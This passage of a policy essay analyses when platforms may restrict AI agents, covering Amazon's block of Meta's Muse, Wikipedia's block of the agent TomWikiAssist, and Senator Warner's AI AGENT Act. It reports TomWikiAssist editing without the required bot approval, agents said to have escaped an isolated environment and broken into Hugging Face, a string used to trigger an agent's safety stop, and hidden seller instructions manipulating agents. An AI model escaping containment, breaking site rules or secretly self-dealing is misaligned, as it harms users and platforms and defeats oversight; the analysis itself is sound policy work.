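Pattison and colleagues accept server load as a legitimate ground for restricting agents, along with fraud, safety, third-party privacy and unlawful conduct. Wikipedia and other sites have documented large increases in automated traffic. Most of that traffic still comes from scrapers collecting training data. The delegation principle does not protect these scrapers, so a site with overloaded servers should limit them first.

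Restrictions based on the other legitimate grounds should also be fairly specific. An online pharmacy could require patients to personally confirm orders for controlled drugs. A messaging service could stop an agent from copying friends' messages to the agent's provider but still let it send replies. A stockbroker may stop an agent from trading on inside information, because its principal may not do that either. But the broker should not exclude every trading agent just because one could break the law.

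Illegitimate grounds include keeping customers' data locked in, protecting a competitive position and favouring the platform's own agent. Companies rarely give these reasons openly, and they are hard to recognise when a company cites security instead. Pattison and colleagues mention an antitrust case against C.R. Bard, which redesigned its biopsy gun so that rivals' needles no longer fitted. Bard lost because the new design achieved nothing else. A similar check works for platforms. If a marketplace blocks outside agents for storing passwords but lets its own assistant store them in the same way, security is probably a pretext.

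Mixed motives are harder to judge. A marketplace may have a real security problem and also profit from shutting out a rival. If the restriction meets all three conditions, the profit should not count against it, because customers need protection from a dangerous agent whether or not the marketplace gains.

### Lost advertising

Publishers have the best case for treating lost advertising as a legitimate ground for restricting agents. When an agent reads an article and gives its user the answer, the publisher pays to serve the page but nobody sees the advertisements, which may not even load if the agent fetches only the page's code. Each reader saves time by using an agent, but if most readers do so, the publisher may be unable to pay its reporters, leaving less for both people and agents to read.

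Pattison and colleagues reply that the law lets people use ad blockers, and that agents have the same effect on advertising. They also find the complaint hollow from large platforms, since many people have accused those platforms of taking publishers' revenue by showing the publishers' content elsewhere. They expect new income from licences, charges for each crawl, and tiny payments that agents negotiate. Tiny payments have been hard to introduce partly because readers don't want to decide whether each article is worth a few cents, but an agent could decide for them. They concede that advertising might collapse before these alternatives mature, and say their principle would then allow restrictions based on cost.

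A site may refuse visitors who block its advertisements, so the comparison with ad blockers does not settle whether it may block agents. A better reply is that blocking is often unnecessary, because a publisher can charge agents instead. A news site that earns two cents in advertising from each person who reads an article could make up the loss by charging an agent two cents to read it. A draft US bill contains rules on such fees. Many small publishers have no practical way to collect these fees yet, which gives them a stronger case for blocking than a publisher that has turned down a fair price.

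A marketplace has a weaker case for restricting agents than a news site does. It still earns its commission when the agent buys the pump. It loses only what sellers pay to influence which pump the shopper notices. If that income falls, the marketplace may have to raise its fees, but shoppers and sellers could at least see what they were paying for.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on Sunday, September 20, less than two weeks after Meta launched it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Meta declined, according to Constantin, and customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke Amazon's terms. Muse was downloaded more than 730,000 times in its first five days, according to *Amazon blocks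 Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026).

Amazon's best reason for blocking Muse is that its terms require agents to identify themselves while browsing, and Muse does not. Amazon also says Meta never told it that Muse would use the store. In its complaint against Perplexity, which the blog Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon argues that it needs agents to identify themselves because they can act inside password-protected accounts. This is convincing, since a platform cannot slow down, warn or investigate an agent it does not recognise. But it justifies blocking Muse only until Muse identifies itself. Amazon wanted Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether, and its statement says that apps should respect a company's decision "about whether or not to participate". On that view, Amazon could still refuse Muse after it began identifying itself.

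Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing the contents. Deutscher adds that each user's Muse runs in its own isolated virtual machine and that a second agent, Sentinel, reviews purchases and other sensitive actions. These measures make Muse less likely to leak passwords, but Meta still holds the passwords. Meta can also, in theory, read the data in a user's virtual machine, though it is testing a version that would make this impossible.

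A large store of shopping passwords is a credible risk even if none have been stolen, although the reports mention no test showing how a thief might get the passwords Muse holds. A milder measure than a block would be to accept a delegation token like the one South and colleagues describe, which would let a customer authorise Muse without giving Meta a password. Amazon would first have to build support for such tokens, so a temporary block seems reasonable.

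Amazon already gives some outside agents access to business accounts. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*, reports that three days after the Muse block, Amazon announced a plugin that lets independent sellers run their Amazon businesses from Anthropic's Claude. A plugin for sellers differs from an agent in a shopper's account, and it doesn't reduce Amazon's advertising. But the plugin makes it hard to argue that Amazon cannot give an outside agent controlled access.

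Amazon's complaint about account data is less convincing. Muse can open a customer's account pages and purchase history if the customer asks it to, which Amazon reportedly regards as "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". Customers may show their own orders to an assistant, so the privacy problem is mainly for other people, such as friends whose addresses appear on gift orders. Amazon could hide those addresses from agents. Amazon also accuses Muse of scraping account data. If Meta were keeping that data for its own purposes, it would be going beyond what the customer authorised, and Amazon would have good reason to stop it.

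Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products that ignore their history. This fits awkwardly with the complaint about purchase history, since an agent cannot take account of orders it is not allowed to see. Poor suggestions mostly affect the customer who chose the agent, and that customer can stop using it. Amazon also has a commercial interest in those pages. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) describes Amazon as one of the retailers that want to keep human attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to suggest more purchases.

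Finally, Amazon compares Muse, as it did Perplexity's Comet, to food delivery apps, which it says respect restaurants' decisions about whether to take part. The comparison fits Perplexity's earlier Buy with Pro feature, which ordered through accounts that Perplexity managed. Muse works for a customer who already has an account, so it is more like a neighbour who collects somebody's takeaway. Amazon also doesn't identify any risk from Muse with this comparison. It repeats the objection that platforms may decide who uses their property, which conflicts with the delegation principle.

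On the public evidence, the test would let Amazon keep Muse out until Muse identified itself and customers could authorise it safely. It would not support permanent exclusion. Meta deserves part of the blame, because it could have made Muse identify itself from the start.

### What retailers have done since

Amazon has kept to its policy. 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a user who posted a similar notice on October 15 after Amazon blocked Grok Bot, an agent from one of Elon Musk's companies. Musk suggested shopping elsewhere and promised that SpaceX would cover the user's losses if Grok Bot bought the wrong thing or leaked card details. A binding promise like this would weaken the case for a ban, because customers would no longer bear the cost of mistakes, but a social media post is weak assurance. On November 10, Marketplace's *AI agents are here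 to help with your online shopping* (2026), a US radio report, still listed Amazon among the sites that had blocked shopping agents.

Other companies have let agents in. Shopify, which provides the software behind many online shops, welcomed Muse, according to Goswami. On October 21, Walmart announced tools that let agents shop for its customers. Sunil (2026), in *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers*, reports these conditions:

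- customers must approve every purchase unless they have given the agent a budget;
- agents may not change the payment method, and may see only the information that a task requires;
- customers can review an agent's purchases separately from their own and switch the agent off at any time;
- Walmart will block agents that break the rules.

Walmart also plans to help an agent find a customer's usual bread or milk without sharing the customer's wider shopping history. That would address Amazon's complaints about personalisation and privacy. Walmart is large enough that other big retailers would struggle to call such measures impractical. But its gateway for agents is still in beta, so its safeguards have little track record. If they prevent most harm over the next year or so, complete bans will be much harder to defend as necessary.

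### TomWikiAssist and spaces for people

Some spaces lose their value if agents take part, even if the agents behave well. Pattison and colleagues accept this as a reason to restrict agents but would treat it as an exception that needs a concrete justification. Wikipedia's treatment of TomWikiAssist, the AI editor it shut out in March 2026, is a useful test.

The agent wrote mostly on AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes one of its new articles as a competent summary that could pass a casual review. After volunteers flagged the writing on March 6, the agent labelled its user page as belonging to an AI. According to the agent's blog post, which Gizmodo quotes, its operator had told it to edit Wikipedia but let it choose the articles. Nobody had applied for the approval that bots need, and Wikipedia also forbids using AI to write articles from scratch.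 An administrator blocked the account.

Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, though people often call this a ban. Under Wikipedia's banning policy, a block is a technical measure that stops an account from editing, mainly to deal with an immediate problem. A ban is a formal prohibition that can cover one page, one topic, contact with particular editors, or the whole site. Editors could have tried a milder measure, such as forbidding TomWikiAssist to create articles. But they didn't know who ran it or whether it would obey, so a reversible block while they found out was proportionate.

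Another of their measures is harder to justify. Before the block, an editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped. About a week later, another editor tried the string again, although by then the agent could edit only its talk page, the public page where editors leave messages for an account. Editors could have closed that page to the agent instead, and soon did. A platform's authority should end at its own site, but such a string might also interrupt work an agent is doing for its operator elsewhere.

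Wikipedia has let approved bots edit it for years. The main tasks it reserves for people are writing new articles and deciding which bots may run. The volunteers who do that work also make most of the rules, so they have a good claim to decide which tasks to reserve. A company that declares its whole platform human-only has a weaker claim, because its users may not agree and it may want to exclude competitors.

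Whoever reserves a space for humans should be able to show that the activity depends on the participants being people. A support group for bereaved parents could easily show this, since members want to talk to others who have lost a child. A marketplace could show it for reviews by people who have fitted a pump, but not for sales of the pump. The operator should also explain why labels or a separate area for agents would not be enough, and keep its own agents out. X could not credibly reserve its conversations for humans while its own agent, Grok, replies to posts. A person who needs software to write because of a disability should still be able to take part, because the rule excludes agents that participate independently, not tools that people use.

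Even a well-justified rule is hard to enforce. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had used home internet addresses and ignored warnings. In a discussion with more than 140 comments, one editor argued that any participant could build an agent that would edit undetected. Old rules against "bot-like" editing may not help, because an agent can work at a human pace. A humans-only rule therefore restricts mainly honest operators. Wikipedia's approval procedure at least gives those operators a reason to come forward.

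### The process that people should get

After the second attempt to stop it, TomWikiAssist posted a complaint on its talk page accusing an editor of harassment and of using a slur ("clanker"). It asked an uninvolved editor to file the complaint formally. Editors then removed its access to the page.

A platform does not owe an agent a hearing, since the agent has no rights of its own to defend, but the person behind it may have a legitimate grievance. TomWikiAssist had posted a name for its operator, but editors could not safely rely on it, and Wikipedia's strict rules against exposing people's identities made it awkward to follow up. An operator who wants notice and an appeal should therefore give the platform a way to contact them. In the pump example, the marketplace already knows who the shopper is, and a signed request would identify the provider.

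The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, gives users rights against platforms that restrict their content or accounts. The table compares the Act with Wikipedia's procedures and with what the shopper's marketplace ought to do.

| Step | The shopper's marketplace | Wikipedia | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Say what agents may do and what leads to a limit | Public policies on bots and AI-written articles | Terms in plain language and a machine-readable format |
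| Notice | Tell the shopper and the provider when a limit begins | A message on the account's talk page | A statement to the user by the time the restriction begins |
| Reasons | Name the rule, the conduct and what would lift the limit | A public log of blocks with reasons | The facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation, and ways to challenge the decision |
| Time to correct | Two weeks for a fault the provider can fix; none in an emergency | Trials for new bots, but immediate blocks for disruption | A warning before suspending users who often post clearly illegal content |
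| Graded sanctions | Slow the agent, then allow only searches, then block it | Bans from a page, a topic or the whole site | A general duty to act proportionately |
| Appeal | Review by a person who did not make the decision | Review by other volunteers | A free complaint for at least six months, with human involvement, then an outside body whose decision is not binding |

The marketplace should almost never close the shopper's account because of an agent's mistake, since the shopper would also lose the ability to buy without the agent. In an emergency, such as when an agent keeps sending faulty orders, the marketplace should stop the agent first and explain soon afterwards.

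Wikipedia's main strength is that outsiders can read its decisions and check whether administrators treat similar accounts alike. The European law does something similar by requiring most platforms to send the reasons for their decisions, without personal data, to a public database. This openness would help address the worry that platforms apply vague rules arbitrarily. But Wikipedia's method depends on volunteers having enough time.

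The Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons probably does not apply when a platform blocks a shopper's delegated agent. The duty covers restrictions that a platform imposes because of information a user has provided, such as a post or a product listing, and the shopper has provided no such information. By contrast, a platform that suspends a posting bot over its posts would have to give the account holder reasons. Legislators could extend the same procedure to delegated agents.

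Amazon met part of this standard when it blocked Muse. It contacted Meta before the block and told customers which terms the agent had broken. But the notice, as quoted in news reports, did not list what Meta could change to restore access. In 2025, Amazon's final deadline gave Perplexity little more than a weekend, which was less unfair than it looks because Perplexity had known about the dispute for months.

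### Who judges, and whether small sites can cope

The platform has to apply the proportionality test first, and it will often be judging its own commercial interests. Courts are more independent but slow. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and all the rulings so far have been preliminary, including the Ninth Circuit's decision in August that it is the user who accesses Amazon. An outside dispute body would be quicker, though a platform could ignore its decisions unless they were binding. A sensible arrangement would use such a body for ordinary disputes and courts for cases that set a precedent. The platform should have to produce its evidence because it holds the records of what the agent did on its site, and the agent's provider should supply its safety tests because it knows the product.

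Even an impartial judge would find parts of the test difficult to apply. A platform can nearly always find a milder measure that works almost as well but costs more. Amazon, for example, could pay staff to watch every agent as it shopped. Necessity therefore has to mean that no milder measure would work about as well at a reasonable cost. Balance is vaguer, and two fair reviewers could easily disagree about it, since it may require comparing a few minutes saved for each of a million shoppers with a small chance that thieves get the shoppers' passwords.

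Platforms should probably have some discretion in close cases of this kind. A reviewer could still overturn a restriction if the platform had no evidence of a risk, ignored an obvious milder measure, or exempted its own agent. Those faults are much easier to check than exactly how a restriction's benefits compare with its drawbacks, and they include the abuses that most worry Pattison and colleagues.

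A small site, such as a recipe blog run by one person, cannot test agents for security flaws or answer appeals from thousands of them. It also has little power over anyone, because visitors can find recipes elsewhere, so there is little reason to hold it to a standard designed for governments. The Digital Services Act exempts platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover from its complaints procedure. A similar exemption from rules on agents could let a small site publish one sentence about its limits and send an automatic message when it refuses one.

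This exemption should not extend to the companies that filter traffic for small sites. If thousands of shops use the same default setting from Cloudflare or Akamai, that setting could shut a shopper's agent out of all of them, much as if one large platform had banned it. The filtering company can afford to test agents, give reasons and hear appeals, because it can spread the cost over all its customers.

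Appeals could become a burden on larger sites too. An agent can write a long complaint in seconds, while a volunteer may need an hour to check it. TomWikiAssist's complaint cited three Wikipedia policies. Platforms should therefore be able to require a person to file the appeal and to allow only one appeal per restriction, unless new evidence appears.

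## Turning the principles into law

The AI AGENT Act, a bill by Democratic Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, is one of the first serious attempts to put such principles into US federal law. It would give customers of the largest platforms a right to act through an agent, and place duties on both the agent's provider and the platform. Warner released a draft for comment on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21. The same day, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the break-in when presenting the bill, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

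According to the U.S. Senate's record, Warner is the only sponsor of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which is still pending in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its two-year term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and a senator would have to introduce it again. Warner probably changed little in the three weeks between the draft and the introduced bill, since both are 25 pages long and Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the bill matches the draft's main provisions.

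### Buying the pump under the draft

Suppose the shopper's marketplace has more than 50 million US customers in a month, the threshold for a "large online platform". Under the Senate draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The agent's provider registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that protects US consumers from dishonest business practices.
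2. The marketplace opens an interface to outside agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, and publishes any fees and usage limits.
3. The shopper appoints the agent, which the draft calls a "custodial user agent". The shopper's authorisation must be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable".
4. The agent sends the marketplace a request that the marketplace can verify, then buys the pump. It gets no more access than the shopper has.
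5. The agent records its actions. The shopper can read the record and withdraw permission at any time.

The table matches the draft's provisions to the principles.

| Principle | What the draft contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | A right to appoint one or more agents | Whether platforms must admit agents that use the ordinary website |
| Duties to the user | Loyalty, care, obedience, privacy and record-keeping, which no contract or consent can waive | Whether records must include offers the agent passed over |
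| Limits on passing authority on | The user must expressly authorise it, and the second agent takes on the same duties | Whether merely asking another agent a question counts |
| Disclosure by agents | Registration and verifiable requests | How a user could act anonymously |
| Disclosure by platforms | Public fees, limits and security standards, with notice of changes | Who tells the user that a platform has refused the agent |
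| Proportional restriction | Fees and limits in proportion to cost, complexity and risk; reasons for refusals and an appeal | How quickly the FTC must decide an appeal |
| Accountability | Penalties that count each affected user separately | Who pays for an agent's mistake |

### A separate entrance for agents

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act on a platform as the user. The bill assumes that agents will use a separate access point, where the platform can apply security rules to them. Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Muse do not work that way. A marketplace could presumably comply by opening the new access point while still blocking agents that use the ordinary one.

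This would be a reasonable bargain if the new interface let agents do everything a user can. It would remove one of Amazon's better objections to Muse, because customers could authorise an agent without giving its provider a password. But platforms could build a poor interface, much as X and Discord already confine agents to APIs whose limits they set. The draft has three safeguards against this. Agents must be able to act "on the same terms as a user". If the platform connects an agent of its own, it must offer rival agents a functionally equivalent interface. And a platform breaks the law if it changes its interface or terms with the purpose or substantial effect of unreasonably undermining agents' access.

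An interface that left out the sellers' compatibility notes would clearly fail the first of these tests. Disputes are more likely over small differences, such as prices that update a few minutes late for outside agents.

Registration is meant to keep dishonest software out. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, gives the example of This Is Your Digital Life, the app that Cambridge Analytica used to collect Facebook users' data. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate those providers. The draft does not specify whether an agent may start work during that time.

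It also counts a person who runs an agent for their own use as a provider, so a shopper with OpenClaw on a home computer would have to register with a federal agency before the agent could buy a pump through the new interface. A short online form would be tolerable, but anything much longer would probably send hobbyists back to the browser, where platforms may block them.

### Commissions, fees and refusals

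The draft forbids an agent to benefit itself "to the detriment of the user". An agent that chose a $450 item over an identical $425 one because the seller paid its provider would break this rule. A provider could still take a commission on the cheapest offer, and Warner's office accepts affiliate links as long as the agent does not put its own interests first. The draft's rule is closer to Maine's rule for people acting under a power of attorney than to the American Law Institute's, which treats an undisclosed payment as a breach in itself. The Institute's version would be easier to enforce, so adding a duty to disclose commissions would be a simple improvement to the draft.

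Users could not waive these duties. That protects people from consenting to conflicts of interest in terms they never read, but it also removes some choices they might want. For example, a provider could not offer a free agent in return for using a customer's data to sell advertising, even if the customer fully understood the deal. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. Warner's office suggests that providers could instead show advertisements that do not depend on tracking users. Without income from such advertisements, the most faithful agents might go mainly to people who can pay for them.

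Platforms could charge agents that make too many requests. Warner's office has in mind an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Any fee must be reasonably proportional to the "cost, complexity, and risk" of providing access. That does not include lost advertising, so the marketplace probably could not charge the pump agent for skipping its sponsored listings. The same rule would hurt a publisher that relies on advertising, but few news sites have 50 million US customers or subscribers, so most could continue to refuse agents or charge them whatever they liked.

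A platform that refuses an agent on privacy or security grounds would have to send the FTC a report and give the provider its reasons. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem, a figure the draft brackets as provisional, and the platform could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted.

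These rules would have improved the handling of Amazon's dispute with Meta. Amazon would have had to file its standard on stored passwords publicly, so Meta would have known what to change. But the ground for appeal is narrower than the proportionality test, because a platform with evidence of a real risk could win even if a milder measure would have worked. Its security standards must still be "reasonably necessary" to address a threat. That latitude seems sensible for close cases. The lack of a deadline is a worse problem, because a provider that Amazon shut out in November could lose the whole Christmas season while it waited.

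### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

Liability is the bill's largest gap. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill does not settle whether the booking binds the user, or how the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider should share the loss. It also does not settle who pays if a seller manipulates an agent with hidden instructions. The firm expects such manipulation to be hard to distinguish from advertising, since honest sellers will also write their listings to appeal to agents.

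The draft gives part of the problem to a working group of nine federal agencies and officials. The group would propose ways to prevent harm "to businesses and the Government" when agents act through fraud, misuse or genuine mistake. Its remit does not cover harm to individual shoppers.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, plans a separate bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents. Such a bill would suit cases like the Hugging Face break-in better than cases like the expensive hotel room. Most losses from shopping agents will probably be small and accidental, so a rule that lets people claim their losses from whoever runs the agent would help more people than Hawley's bill.

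### Can anyone check whether an agent is loyal?

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) sympathises with the aims of Warner's bill but doubts that anyone can yet enforce it. Goodman argues that a reliable record of what an agent did and why might reveal that it was secretly working for a platform. But current models cannot reliably explain their actions, and when several agents interact, investigators may not be able to trace a bad outcome to any one of them.

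The draft requires less than this, because it covers records of actions and not of reasons. Ordinary software can log that an agent opened two listings and bought from the second. It will be harder for the FTC to decide whether a payment influenced the choice. Repeating test errands while varying only who pays the provider would give fairly good evidence. Goodman, who led a 2024 federal report on AI accountability, also thinks that premature requirements can force auditing methods to improve if the government supports the people developing those methods. That is plausible, though providers would need to know what counts as reasonable compliance before the methods exist.

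Goodman's second doubt is about users' interests. Shoppers weigh price against quality, status and ethics, and may not be able to explain the balance to an agent. If the agent has to infer it, a plausible mistake will be hard to distinguish from self-dealing.

The FTC would usually not have to make that distinction. The draft separately forbids an agent to act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations, and requires the care of an ordinarily prudent person. An agent that passed over an identical pump at a lower price could violate these duties whether its provider had a secret deal or the agent had misread the page. Motive would mainly affect the size of the penalty. Goodman's objection is stronger for purchases that depend on taste, such as a holiday or a sofa, and for those the agent should show the user a few options before it buys.

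### The FTC's independence

Under the bill, the FTC would register and deregister providers, set special terms for particular industries and hear providers' appeals. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman therefore warns that the bill, especially its registration system, assumes more independence than the FTC now has.

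An administration could delay the registration of a provider it disliked, or threaten to deregister it. The draft would also let the FTC deregister a provider whose agent "has violated" a duty, although another clause attributes violations to the provider only when they form a pattern. Warner's office describes the power as applying to repeat violations. If that is the intention, the deregistration clause should say so, because almost any large provider will have an agent that makes at least one mistake.

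Independent certification would help somewhat. A provider approved by a recognised body would be presumed to comply unless the FTC rebutted that with evidence. But the FTC chooses which bodies to recognise. A stronger protection would be to make registration automatic after a short period unless the FTC gave reasons that a court could review.

### Large platforms and consumer uses

In June, Senators Grassley and Klobuchar revived a related bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would ban the largest platforms from discriminatory conduct that stifles competition. The Miami Herald reported that technology groups declared their opposition before the official announcement, arguing that the bill would hurt consumers and single out successful businesses.

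Both complaints could apply to Warner's bill. Its most serious risk to consumers is weaker security, because a new interface gives attackers another target. The draft would let platforms set security standards and exclude an agent while its provider fixes a fault. This does not remove the risk, but agents already visit platforms through the browser, where platforms have much less control over them.

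The threshold singles out big companies with some justification, since they can afford to build an interface and customers find it harder to do without them. But a platform with 51 million customers would owe agents all of these duties, while one with 49 million would owe none. Requiring medium-sized platforms at least to publish their rules and give reasons for refusals would make the difference less abrupt.

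The draft has two other gaps in coverage. It regulates consumer-facing services, so it would not apply directly to Cloudflare or Akamai, even though their default settings can block an agent from thousands of shops at once. It also counts "customers or subscribers" without defining a customer, so a social network could argue that its free users are neither.

Goodman describes the bill as confined to commerce, which leaves platforms free to favour themselves in promoting speech but avoids the most serious First Amendment objections. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court strongly signalled that the Constitution protects platforms' choices in moderating content. But the draft goes somewhat beyond commerce, because it covers social media and would let an agent manage a user's posts. A social network might argue that the government was forcing it to publish software's speech. A fair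 reply is that the user could have posted the same words by hand, and that the network could still remove them under rules that apply to everyone.

The bill does little for agents with their own accounts because the right it grants belongs to existing customers. It would not help an AI editor join Wikipedia, for example.

### What existing US law can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against some deception involving AI agents. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a provider advertises that its agent "always finds the lowest price" but the agent steers customers to sellers that pay the provider, the FTC has a straightforward case. It might also have a case against a marketplace that tells customers it blocks agents to keep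 customers secure when its real purpose is to protect its advertising.

But deception law mostly holds companies to what they have led people to believe. A provider that clearly explained its commissions and promised nothing about loyalty would be hard to prosecute. Warner's bill would create a duty of loyalty regardless of what the provider had promised.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A provider that stored shopping passwords carelessly could easily meet all three conditions. A marketplace that blocked the pump agent probably would not, because the shopper could order by hand or go elsewhere. The argument that blocking is unfair is stronger for a customer whose disability makes the website unusable without an agent.

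The FTC also usually cannot collect a civil penalty the first time a company breaks Section 5's general ban, but it can seek one when a company knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule. The draft would treat every violation as a breach of such a rule and count each affected user separately, so a provider that cheated a million customers could face a very large penalty.

Competition law offers less help with access. A provider that sued a marketplace for monopolisation would have to define the relevant market, show that the marketplace dominated it, and prove that the exclusion harmed competition. Amazon could point to Walmart, which now admits agents. The provider would also face the rule in *Trinko* that companies have no general duty to help their rivals. The exception in *Aspen Skiing* involved a resort that stopped selling a joint ski pass it had offered with a smaller competitor for years.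 A platform that has never admitted outside agents has not ended any such cooperation. Warner's draft leaves competition law as it is and creates a separate duty to give access.

### The European Union

Goodman compares the bill to the EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that requires very large "gatekeeper" companies to open parts of their services to others. A company normally qualifies if it meets certain financial tests and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The law covers Amazon's marketplace.

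The Act does not give the shopper a general right to bring an agent. Its main duties on interoperability, which means letting different companies' products work together, concern operating systems and messaging apps. The provision that comes closest requires a gatekeeper to give users, and third parties they authorise, free and continuous access to the data the users have provided or generated. An agent could therefore use the shopper's order history to find the exact dishwasher model, but this provision would not entitle it to place an order. Goodman adds that interoperability has been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple, and the FTC may face the same difficulty.

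Regulators have also used ordinary competition law, as in the dispute over WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant from its interface for businesses. The change would have left Meta's own assistant with no comparable rival there. The messaging duties in the Digital Markets Act let users of one messaging service write to users of another, but they do not open WhatsApp to AI assistants. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms under competition law, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that it provisionally considered the exclusion an abuse of a dominant position and intended to order a temporary remedy. In March, Meta offered rivals access in Europe for a fee.

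European authorities intervened within months, while Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025, has produced only preliminary rulings. But the European case concerns assistants with their own WhatsApp accounts, which people message as they would a business, so it does not establish that a user may send a delegated agent into their own account. Meta's offer also shows why a right of access needs a rule about price, since a high enough fee can exclude a rival as effectively as a ban. Warner's draft would tie the fee to the platform's costs and risks.

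The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mainly concerns the safety of AI systems and gives agents no right of access. It regulates systems according to their risk, and a shopping agent would not normally count as high-risk. Its most relevant rule requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the shopper's agent haggled with a seller by email, its provider would probably have to ensure that the seller knew it was an AI. If the agent simply bought the pump at the marketplace's checkout, it would not be dealing with a person, and the rule would not require it to identify itself to the site.

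## What research on algorithmic governance would have to find out

Legislators who write rules for agents need to know how platforms treat agents now, but there is little evidence. Research on algorithmic governance covers both how organisations govern people with algorithms and how people can govern the algorithms, but most of it concerns software that does something quite different from buying a product for a user.

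### From bots and news feeds to agents

According to Makhortykh and colleagues, research on automated accounts had by 2022 concentrated on bots that manipulate public opinion. They think heavy media coverage encouraged this focus, and they cite critics who say participants in the debate overestimated what the bots could achieve. Even research on platforms' technical controls was mostly about how to tell bots from people.

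Other researchers have studied the platforms' own algorithms, including those that remove posts and those that decide what each person sees. In *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017) looked at search results, news feeds and online shops, where personalisation prevents people from knowing what others see. They developed Robin, a browser plug-in for monitoring personalised media, with a procedure for informed consent and a list of approved websites.

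In both kinds of research, the software influences users for somebody else's purposes. An AI agent acts for the user, and the platform's algorithms may in turn influence the agent. In *Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) consider whether tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to, would weaken or strengthen if buyers and sellers both used agents. They also ask whether agents that deal with one another will develop norms that conflict with society's values. Researchers cannot answer either question by studying one agent in one shop.

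Donnat argues in *Governing AI Economic Agency* that the risk to the wider economy depends on the combination of an agent and the access it gets. Donnat also replaces a single autonomy score with eight functions, such as planning, making decisions, carrying them out and managing other agents. An agent that plans freely but cannot place orders might get the same overall score as one that follows a script but orders by itself, yet only the second can overspend. An audit should therefore record what the agent could do by itself as well as what the site allowed.

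### What evidence can and cannot settle

Evidence matters most for proportional restriction. Researchers could largely determine whether a block is suitable and necessary by studying traffic records and testing milder limits. Whether its benefits outweigh its harms is partly a question of values, because no measurement can establish how many lost minutes are as bad as one stolen password.

Evidence can also weaken or strengthen the argument for a principle. Pattison and colleagues expect that if platforms disclose how they treat agents, users will be able to leave platforms that block agents. Researchers could check whether users do leave. If hardly any do, disclosure alone is a weak remedy, and the case for a right of access is stronger.

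A survey of current practice can't establish what platforms ought to do. If every large marketplace banned agents, the ban could still be unfair. Bodo and colleagues mention a related gap, the lack of established benchmarks for judging the changes researchers measure. Auditors might find that people who use agents pay 2% more, but somebody still has to decide whether 2% is too much. Researchers should publish that threshold before they collect the data, so that they can't choose one that suits the result.

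*Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) suggests checking whether a platform's controls restrict outside agents but not its own. An auditor can test this by giving the platform's agent and an outside agent the same task, but deciding whether a control is stricter than the risk requires takes judgement.

### Whether platforms enforce the rules they publish

Makhortykh and colleagues relied on documents, so they could describe how platforms intended to govern bots but not what the platforms did. They recommended that later researchers run test agents.

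*Social Media Bot Policies* (2024) tested bots on eight social networks, including X, TikTok and LinkedIn. The bots logged in and published AI-generated posts on all eight, so the platforms missed some bots they might have wanted to catch. The experiment didn't measure how often platforms punish bots that follow the rules, which matters more for the complaint that enforcement is arbitrary. A researcher could test that by running two groups of harmless bots on a platform, one that follows every published rule and one that omits a required label. If the platform suspended both groups equally often, the labeling rule would not explain the suspensions.

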